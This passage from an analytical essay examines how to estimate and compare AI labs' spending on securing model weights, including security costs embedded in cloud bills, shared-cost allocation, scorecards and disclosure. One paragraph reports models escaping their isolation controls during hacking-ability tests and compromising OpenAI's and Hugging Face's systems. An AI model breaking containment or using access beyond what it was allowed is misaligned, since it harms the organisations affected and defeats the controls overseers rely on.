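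Kahn reports $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research in the same six months, more than the entire computing line in the table. The $9.7 billion probably includes other research expenses, so it is a bad base for estimating the cost of embedded security.

Anthropic's accounts may also become harder to compare from year to year. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), the partner in a typical cloud deal buys and installs the chips and other equipment, which make up around 80 percent of a data centre's cost. Anthropic is starting to buy chips for some dedicated sites that other companies operate. The cost of security features built into those chips would count as Anthropic's capital spending and reach its expenses gradually, as the chips depreciate. Its reported capital spending would rise even if the chips were no better protected than rented ones.

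Less is known about OpenAI, which does not appear to have published a security budget either. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. Applying a security percentage to everything OpenAI paid Microsoft that year would overstate the security cost in its cloud bill, because the payments probably include a share of OpenAI's revenue, which doesn't pay for security.

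### Dividing the provider's security spending by its revenue

The quickest estimate takes the share of a provider's revenue that it spends on security and applies it to the lab's bill:

embedded security cost = lab's cloud bill × (provider's security spending ÷ provider's revenue)

The cloud companies don't regularly publish their security spending, so it has to be estimated from rough substitutes. After a White House meeting in August 2021, Microsoft pledged $20 billion for cybersecurity over five years and Google pledged $10 billion. Microsoft's pledge averages $4 billion a year, which was about 2.4 percent of its revenue in the 2021 financial year and 1.4 percent in 2025. Google's averages $2 billion a year, about 0.8 percent of its parent company's 2021 revenue.

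Microsoft has also said that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on its security overhaul. Assuming each cost $250,000 a year, the total would be $8.5 billion, or about 3.5 percent of the company's revenue in the 2024 financial year. This estimate and the previous one differ by more than a factor of two, although both are based on reasonable readings of Microsoft's public statements.

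The main error is that these are averages for a whole company. Microsoft's spending also protects Windows and Office, and its pledge included work on security products that it sells. Chips also account for an unusually large share of the price of AI computing, so a guard adds a smaller percentage to the bill for a hall of AI chips than for a hall of cheaper servers. For both reasons, the company-wide ratio is probably too high for a lab's bill, although it could be too low if the provider doesn't count security work by its ordinary engineers.

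The provider's profit causes a smaller difference. Suppose a provider has $100 in revenue and $70 in costs, including $3 for security. Security is then 3 percent of revenue but 4.3 percent of costs. Taking 3 percent of the lab's bill estimates what the provider spends on security for the lab, while taking 4.3 percent estimates what the lab pays for that security, if the provider earns the same margin on everything.

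### Pricing the same protection from scratch

Another approach is to list the protection a provider supplies and estimate what the lab would pay to build it itself. RAND's suggestion of about 100 security staff for SL4 is a starting point. At an assumed $400,000 each, they would cost $40 million a year.

Staffing one guard post for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, allowing for holidays and sickness. If each guard costs $80,000 a year, one post costs $400,000 a year. Ten posts at each of eight sites would cost $32 million, bringing the total to $72 million.

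That figure is still far from complete because it omits security chips, shielding, cameras and the many engineers who secure a provider's software. Some of these have such high fixed costs that a lab could hardly buy them in the same form. For example, designing a system like Nitro would cost nearly as much for one customer as for thousands.

The cost of security is hard to estimate from the price of a whole data centre. Amazon's planned government capacity works out at about $38 billion per gigawatt, while industry estimates in 2025 for ordinary AI data centres ranged from roughly $35 billion to $60 billion. Differences in chips and construction therefore obscure any premium for security.

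If the list is complete, the main error of this method is overstating what the provider spends on the lab, because the provider spreads its fixed costs over many customers. The method is still useful for estimating what a lab would have to spend to keep the same protection if it left the cloud.

### Comparing ordinary and high-security cloud regions

Some providers sell similar machines in ordinary regions and in restricted regions for government work, and the price gap between them looks like the price of security. In 2025, AWS listed the m5.large, a common small virtual machine, at 9.6 cents an hour in its standard Virginia region and 12.1 cents in GovCloud, about 26 percent more.

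But the same machine cost 11.2 cents in AWS's ordinary Northern California region and 15.3 cents in São Paulo. São Paulo was more expensive than GovCloud, even though AWS doesn't sell it as a high-security region. Electricity, taxes, land and the size of a region all affect the price. GovCloud's price also has to cover compliance paperwork and a rule that only US citizens in the United States may operate it.

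Contract length can affect price as much as location does. According to Rijo, Anthropic attributed its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 largely to $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which it said cost significantly more than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts. Someone who compared a short contract at one site with a long one at another could mistake the premium for short-term computing for the cost of security. Labs also negotiate their own prices, so list prices for small machines may be a poor guide to the price of a large cluster of AI chips.

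Even a clean comparison would measure only the cost of the extra security in the restricted region. It would leave out the guards, locks and network defence already included in the ordinary price, which account for most of the embedded cost that the estimate is meant to measure.

| Method | Data available | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's security spending divided by revenue | Multi-year pledges; Microsoft's count of engineers | Averages over products unrelated to AI computing; probably too high |
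| Cost of building the same protection | RAND's staffing suggestions; market wages | Too low if the list is incomplete; otherwise too high, because it ignores sharing |
| Price gap between cloud regions | Public list prices | Includes costs unrelated to security and omits the security in the ordinary price |

### Why a shared fence has no single correct price

Some disagreement would remain even with better data, because much of a provider's security spending is a joint cost. One fence protects every tenant of a data centre, and the provider would need nearly all of it even if one tenant left.

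At a hypothetical site, the fence and guards cost $2 million a year. The site has four tenants, one of them a lab that uses half the electricity and a fifth of the floor space. The lab's share is $1 million if the cost is divided by electricity use, $400,000 if it is divided by floor space, and $500,000 if it is divided equally. The lab adds nothing to the cost if the provider would have paid for the same security without it, but a lab with the site to itself would need the full $2 million of security.

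All these answers are arithmetically correct. The lab's share can be anywhere from the amount it adds to the cost (here zero) to the amount it would spend alone (here $2 million), and choosing a figure within that range requires a rule. One such rule, from game theory, is the Shapley value. Each tenant pays the average amount it would add to the cost on arrival, taken over every order in which the tenants could arrive. Here the first tenant always needs the full fence and the others add nothing. Each of the four tenants is first in a quarter of the orders, so each pays $500,000. The rule is reasonable, but choosing it is a judgement about fairness and doesn't establish who caused the cost.

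The cost of protection that only one tenant needs is easier to assign. If the lab asks for stronger barriers and extra guards that raise the total to $3 million, the lab pays the additional $1 million under this rule. Its share becomes $1.5 million, while the others still pay $500,000 each. An assessor should therefore ask for a separate figure for measures built specially for the lab, and treat the lab's share of all other security costs as a range.

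If a campus serves only one lab, the cost of its fence doesn't have to be divided among customers. Other security costs are still shared, because the team that defends the provider's network and the engineers who designed its security chips serve many sites.

### An invented $12 billion bill

Suppose a lab pays $12 billion a year for cloud computing and has its own security budget of $150 million. Both amounts and the table's three rates of embedded security are invented. The estimates based on Microsoft's and Google's statements range from about 0.8 to 3.5 percent, so the 5 percent rate is deliberately high.

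| Share of bill that pays for security | Embedded security cost | Total with the lab's own budget | Part of the total visible in that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $120 million | $270 million | 56% |
| 3% | $360 million | $510 million | 29% |
| 5% | $600 million | $750 million | 20% |

In this example, the lab's own budget would account for between a fifth and just over half of the total. The $480 million gap between the lowest and highest estimates is more than three times that budget, so even knowing the lab's own spending exactly would leave the total very uncertain.

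The result also depends on how the lab records credits. Suppose it pays $2 billion of its $12 billion bill with credits and reports only the other $10 billion as an expense. At 3 percent, the embedded security cost would then come to $300 million instead of $360 million, though the provider did the same work. The estimate should therefore start from the value of the computing before credits. Who bore the other $60 million is a separate question.

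A fixed percentage works badly for a lab whose bill is growing fast. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes, and it nearly quadrupled in a year. At a constant 3 percent, the estimated security cost would nearly quadruple too. The real cost probably grew more slowly, since a provider that adds chips to an existing building doesn't need a new fence. Anthropic's expensive short-term computing would also inflate the estimate, because using a fixed percentage would treat a higher price for the same machines as more spending on security.

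Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile from an investment research firm, puts the company's compute and infrastructure expense at $18.808 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Each percentage point of that expense attributed to security equals about $188 million. No public figure shows what percentage is correct, so any estimate of Anthropic's embedded security cost should state the percentage it assumes and include a range.

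## Comparing a lab's security spending with that of an integrated developer

An estimate of the embedded security cost covers only the lab's side of the comparison. The comparison also needs the integrated developer's spending on protecting model weights, and none of the security figures that large technology companies have published shows this. Those figures cover the whole company, often including products it sells.

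### What the large companies have published

The best-known figures are the five-year pledges that Microsoft and Google made at the White House in August 2021. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021), Microsoft's $20 billion was meant to "integrate cyber security by design and deliver advanced security solutions". Windows Central's *Microsoft commits $20 billion to advance cybersecurity following meeting with President Biden* (2021) quotes a post by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying the money would "advance our security solutions". "Solutions" probably refers, at least in part, to products that Microsoft sells. Redmondmag's *Microsoft 20B Cybersecurity Investment* (2021) noted that the company used the occasion to promote its Azure security products to federal agencies. In January 2023, Microsoft said its security business had brought in more than $20 billion over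 the previous year, more than its entire five-year pledge.

Google said its $10 billion would include expanding "zero-trust" programmes (which check every user and device, including those already inside the network), helping to secure the software supply chain, and improving open-source security. Some of that work could help protect Gemini's weights, but much of the open-source work benefits other companies.

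At the meeting, Amazon pledged free security training for the public and free login devices for AWS account holders, but gave no dollar figure. Microsoft's and Google's five-year pledges ended in August 2026, and neither company appears to have published an account of what it spent.

The count of 34,000 full-time engineers first appeared in Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024), a September progress report on the company's Secure Future Initiative, which began in November 2023. The April 2025 edition, *Securing our future* (2025), described the same number as working full time for 11 months. That is 374,000 engineer-months, which would average 22,000 engineers over the 17 months since the initiative began. At an assumed $250,000 per engineer, the yearly cost would be $5.5 billion instead of the $8.5 billion implied by 34,000. The April report may simply have repeated the September count,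 in which case the higher figure is closer to the actual cost.

The November 2025 edition of *Securing our future* raised the count to 35,000 and described work on Azure, Microsoft 365, Windows, Surface computers and Microsoft's security products. The July 2026 summary, also titled *Securing our future*, gives no count but reports results, such as phishing-resistant login protection on 99.97 percent of user-device combinations. These results are more useful than a headcount for judging Microsoft's security, but they can't be converted into a budget figure.

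Newer figures from Google and Meta are also hard to compare with a lab's security spending. In March 2025, Google agreed to buy the security company Wiz for $32 billion, but that is the price of a business that sells security to others. Facebook, now Meta, said in 2021 that it had spent more than $13 billion on "safety and security" since 2016 and had 40,000 people working on them. That total includes content moderation, which does not protect model weights.

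### How to make the comparison

A fair comparison takes five steps:

1. **Choose the same boundary for both firms.** A broad boundary takes in everything that protects the weights and the systems around them, whoever does the work. A narrow one takes in only the team that works on weights. Either is defensible if both firms get the same one.
2. **Add the lab's embedded cost.** This applies under the broad boundary. Copies on managed model services need a separate estimate, because the lab's cloud bill may not cover them.
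3. **Allocate the large firm's shared cost.** The assessor removes spending on products for sale, assigns anything that serves only AI to AI, and divides the rest by a stated rule.
4. **Choose a denominator.** Total spending on AI is a reasonable default, provided both firms count it in the same way.
5. **Report a range.** The result should show the lowest and highest plausible values of every assumption, and whether the ranking changes between them.

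Some spending is hard to classify as either safety or security. For example, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests of hacking ability in which OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stronger isolation for such tests protects other people from the model rather than preventing theft of its weights, but some of the same engineers and controls may do both jobs. One firm could record the cost as safety and another as security, so an assessor has to ask each firm how it classified the cost.

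A large firm's shared security costs are also hard to divide between AI and its other businesses. Microsoft says that after the 2023 email breach it moved its signing keys into protected hardware and one of its signing services onto confidential virtual machines. That work reduces a risk to many Azure customers, possibly including labs, so some of its cost should count as AI security spending. The cost of safer firmware for Surface laptops should count only to the extent that people who handle the weights use those laptops.

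An assessor may count the same security spending twice when an integrated developer also sells cloud services. Google's guards protect both Claude and Gemini at sites that hold both, and Anthropic helps pay for them through its cloud bill. If an assessor counts that money as Anthropic's embedded cost, they should subtract it from Google's total. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX, so if it keeps weights there, its total should include an embedded cost too.

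### A worked comparison with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a standalone lab spends $20 billion a year, including $12 billion paid to cloud providers, and has its own security budget of $200 million. An integrated developer spends $50 billion a year on AI and $4 billion on security across the whole company, including $150 million for a team that protects its models. Suppose also that 3 percent of the lab's cloud bill pays for security and that a quarter of the integrated developer's security spending supports AI.

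The lab's own security budget is $200 million, or 1.0 percent of its spending. Including the embedded security cost of $360 million brings the total to $560 million, or 2.8 percent. A quarter of the integrated developer's security spending is $1 billion, or 2.0 percent of its AI spending. Its model-security team alone accounts for 0.3 percent of its AI spending.

| What the comparison counts | Lab | Integrated developer | Higher share |
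|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's own budget; a quarter of company-wide security | 1.0% | 2.0% | Integrated developer |
| Lab's own budget; model-security team only | 1.0% | 0.3% | Lab |
| Own budget plus embedded cost; a quarter of company-wide security | 2.8% | 2.0% | Lab |
| Own budget plus embedded cost; model-security team only | 2.8% | 0.3% | Lab |

A critic of the lab could cite the first row, in which the integrated developer spends twice as large a share on security, while the lab's press office could cite the last row, in which the lab spends about nine times as large a share. The arithmetic is correct in both rows, but each row draws the boundary differently for the two firms.

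The second row compares two internal budgets, but not fairly, because the lab's $200 million also pays for office security, laptops and the protection of customers' data. If only $60 million of it goes to protecting weights, the lab's share for weights alone is 0.3 percent, the same as the integrated developer's.

The third row is therefore the best of the four, but its result depends on the assumption that 3 percent of the lab's cloud bill pays for security. To match the integrated developer's 2.0 percent, the lab needs total security spending of $400 million. Its own budget supplies $200 million, so the other $200 million, or about 1.7 percent of its $12 billion cloud bill, has to come from the cloud provider's security spending. The lab ranks higher only if the actual share is above 1.7 percent. Rough estimates based on Microsoft's and Google's public statements range from about 0.8 to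 3.5 percent, so they don't settle which company ranks higher.

The assumption that a quarter of the large firm's security supports AI matters just as much:

| Share of company-wide security assigned to AI | Integrated developer's result | Embedded share at which the lab matches it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | None needed; the lab is already ahead |
| 25% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 5.0% |

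The lab spends an estimated 1.5 to 3.1 percent on security, assuming embedded shares of 0.8 to 3.5 percent. The integrated developer spends an estimated 0.8 to 3.2 percent, assuming allocations of 10 to 40 percent. The lab's range falls entirely within the developer's, so the evidence doesn't show which of the two firms spends the larger share.

Double counting could change the result again. If cloud customers' bills cover $1.5 billion of the integrated developer's $4 billion in security spending, $2.5 billion is left to allocate. A quarter of that is $625 million, or 1.25 percent of the developer's AI spending, and the lab would match that percentage with an embedded share of 0.4 percent.

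### Choosing the denominator

A lab and an integrated developer would account for the $50 billion in the example differently. A cloud provider buys chips, spreads their cost over several years and recovers it through rent, so the lab's bill is already close to a yearly cost. An integrated developer buys its own chips, so its cash spending in a year of heavy construction can be far above its yearly cost.

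Suppose $30 billion of the integrated developer's $50 billion was spent on new chips and buildings, and a year's depreciation on all its AI equipment, old and new, is $10 billion. Counting depreciation instead of those purchases brings its yearly cost to $30 billion. The same $1 billion of security spending is then 3.3 percent of the total, higher than the lab's 2.8 percent. Any security equipment within the $1 billion would also have to be counted by depreciation instead of purchase price.

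Contract commitments are an even worse denominator because they cover many years. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A hypothetical yearly security budget of $200 million would be 0.025 percent of that, which would look alarmingly low but mean very little.

Percentages also make small firms look better. Designing a security chip or hiring a team to hunt for spies costs about the same whether a firm's total spending is $20 billion or $50 billion, so a larger firm can buy equal protection with a smaller share. In the example, the lab spends a higher percentage on security under the original assumptions, but the integrated developer spends $1 billion to the lab's $560 million. The dollar amount is more relevant to how much security a firm can buy, while the percentage is more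 relevant to how much priority it gives security among its expenses.

Staff numbers avoid some of these problems. RAND suggests that security staff make up 5 percent of headcount for SL3, so a lab with 4,000 employees would need a security team of 200. An outsider could check the size of that team more easily than a budget, but it leaves out the provider's staff.

### Effort and protection

All these calculations measure a firm's effort rather than how well it is protected. A firm can spend heavily on the wrong things, and a thief may need only one undefended route. High spending can even result from poor security. Petri's *Microsoft Reinforces Cybersecurity Commitment in Latest Secure Future Initiative Report* recounts that Microsoft began its huge initiative after hackers based in China had read US officials' email. The breach would therefore have raised Microsoft's place in a ranking by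 number of security engineers or dollars spent.

Security budgets also leave out some of the most important sacrifices that security requires. Brianna Rosen, a former official on the US National Security Council who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's security, said that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting employees' access. Mehta reports that these measures could slow model development. A lab that accepted such delays could be much safer without spending much more on security, because it would mainly give up research time.

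Security spending is still evidence of a lab's priorities, since the money could have bought more chips. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argued that competition pushes AI companies to neglect security. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*, he said a company that gives security more than 2 percent of its thinking time falls behind its rivals. Arora has an interest in the claim because he sells security products, and the 2 percent appears to be a figure of speech. But the incentive he describes is real, and Rosen's point about slower development supports it.

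Hiring is another sign of priorities. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from US intelligence agencies. RAND wants a security team at SL4 to include ten people with experience of state attacks. Hiring them would take up very little of a $200 million budget, but it might do more to protect the weights than any other spending of that size.

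Changes in one firm's security share over time are more reliable evidence of its priorities than a comparison between two firms. Suppose a lab's security budget rises from $100 million to $200 million in a year, while its total spending rises from $5 billion to $20 billion. Security's share of spending falls from 2 to 1 percent. Many errors in the method are the same in both years, so they can't easily explain the fall. The share can fall without neglect because some security costs are fixed, but the lab should be able to explain why it fell.

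### Neuberger's criticism of the labs

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who earlier led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, commented on the labs' security spending in the December 2026 Financial Times report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, she thinks the spending doesn't match the dangers the labs describe. Mehta quotes her as saying that they could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

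The labs have described the risks in strong terms. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic joined AWS, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations in an open letter urging governments and technology companies to act at once on AI-driven cyberattacks (Sabin, 2026, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*).

The spending half of Neuberger's claim is harder to check because the published accounts give no budget for either lab. They also don't make clear whether she meant only the labs' own security teams or also the security they pay for through their cloud bills. Anthropic's reported reply disputed how RAND had assessed the company but did not address its spending. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it was investing heavily in stronger security but gave no figure.

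Anthropic, at least, doesn't seem to be short of money. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion in late October, before its public offering. He also thinks the prospectus understates both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The cash supports Neuberger's view that the labs could do more. But money alone isn't enough for a lab to quickly get chips with new security features, or to persuade a landlord to shield a building already full of machines.

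Neuberger's criticism is more useful than a ranking of firms because it compares spending with the risk. The developer that spends the most may still spend too little. A lab might underspend even after careful calculation. Suppose a measure costs $500 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points, and a theft would cost the lab $10 billion and everyone else $30 billion. On average, the measure would save the lab $200 million a year, which is less than it costs, so the lab has no financial reason to buy it. But it would save the lab and everyone else a combined $800 million a year, so it is worth buying for society as a whole. A legal requirement of the kind Neuberger wants could get labs to buy such measures, though nobody has reliable numbers for either the chance of theft or the harm.

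### How public scorecards treat security

Several organisations grade AI companies on safety. The best-known scorecard is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Its December 2025 edition graded eight companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. None of these areas is devoted to the security of model weights, which the index covers mainly through what companies promise in their safety frameworks.

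SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well companies manage risk, based on what they have published. One of its criteria is "containment measures", which include protection against theft of the weights. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman launched in 2024, gave security its own category.

None of the three appears to adjust its scores for dependence on cloud providers, which could make a standalone lab's score too low or too high. A lab gets no credit for renting from a provider with excellent hardware protection if the lab's own documents don't describe that protection, and it keeps its score after adding a weakly guarded site as long as its policy stays the same. An integrated developer writes the policy and runs most of the sites itself, so its policy at least covers the staff who run them.

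A scorecard could score the controls a lab runs separately from those its providers run, and mark the provider's part "unknown" where nobody has published evidence. The overall score for weight security should depend mostly on the least secure site that holds the newest model, because an average across sites would obscure one weak site among several strong ones.

Scorecards don't appear to use security spending either, which is sensible because a grade based on published budgets would favor whichever firm defined security spending most broadly.

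### What companies would have to disclose

A few yearly figures would replace most of the guesses in the worked comparison:

| Who would publish it | Figure | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone lab | Its own security spending, with the part for weights shown separately | Whether its narrow total matches another firm's |
| Standalone lab | Its cloud bill before credits, and any payments for extra security | The base for the embedded cost, and the cost of measures built for it alone |
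| Cloud provider | Security costs at its AI data centres as a share of computing revenue | The embedded share, now a guess |
| Integrated developer | Security spending without products for sale, the part assigned to AI, and the rule for dividing it | The allocation |
| Integrated developer | The part of that spending covered by cloud customers' bills | Double counting |
| Both developers | Yearly AI costs, with depreciation in place of equipment purchases | The denominator |

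The cloud provider's figure is the most useful, because no lab can calculate it from its own accounts. It is also the figure a provider has least reason to publish, since customers could use it to bargain over prices.

Current rules don't require AI developers or cloud providers to report what they spend on security. A 2023 rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risks, but not to disclose their spending. OpenAI has proposed that governments require developers, and the services that host and run models, to secure the systems they control. If governments adopt such a rule, they could also require both labs and their cloud providers to report their security spending.

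Companies have good reason to keep site-by-site security budgets private, since the details could show a thief which building is weakest. A yearly total wouldn't reveal this, so companies would have a poor case for withholding it on the grounds that it helps attackers. An auditor could check the details in confidence and publish only the totals, along with what spending they include and how shared costs were allocated.
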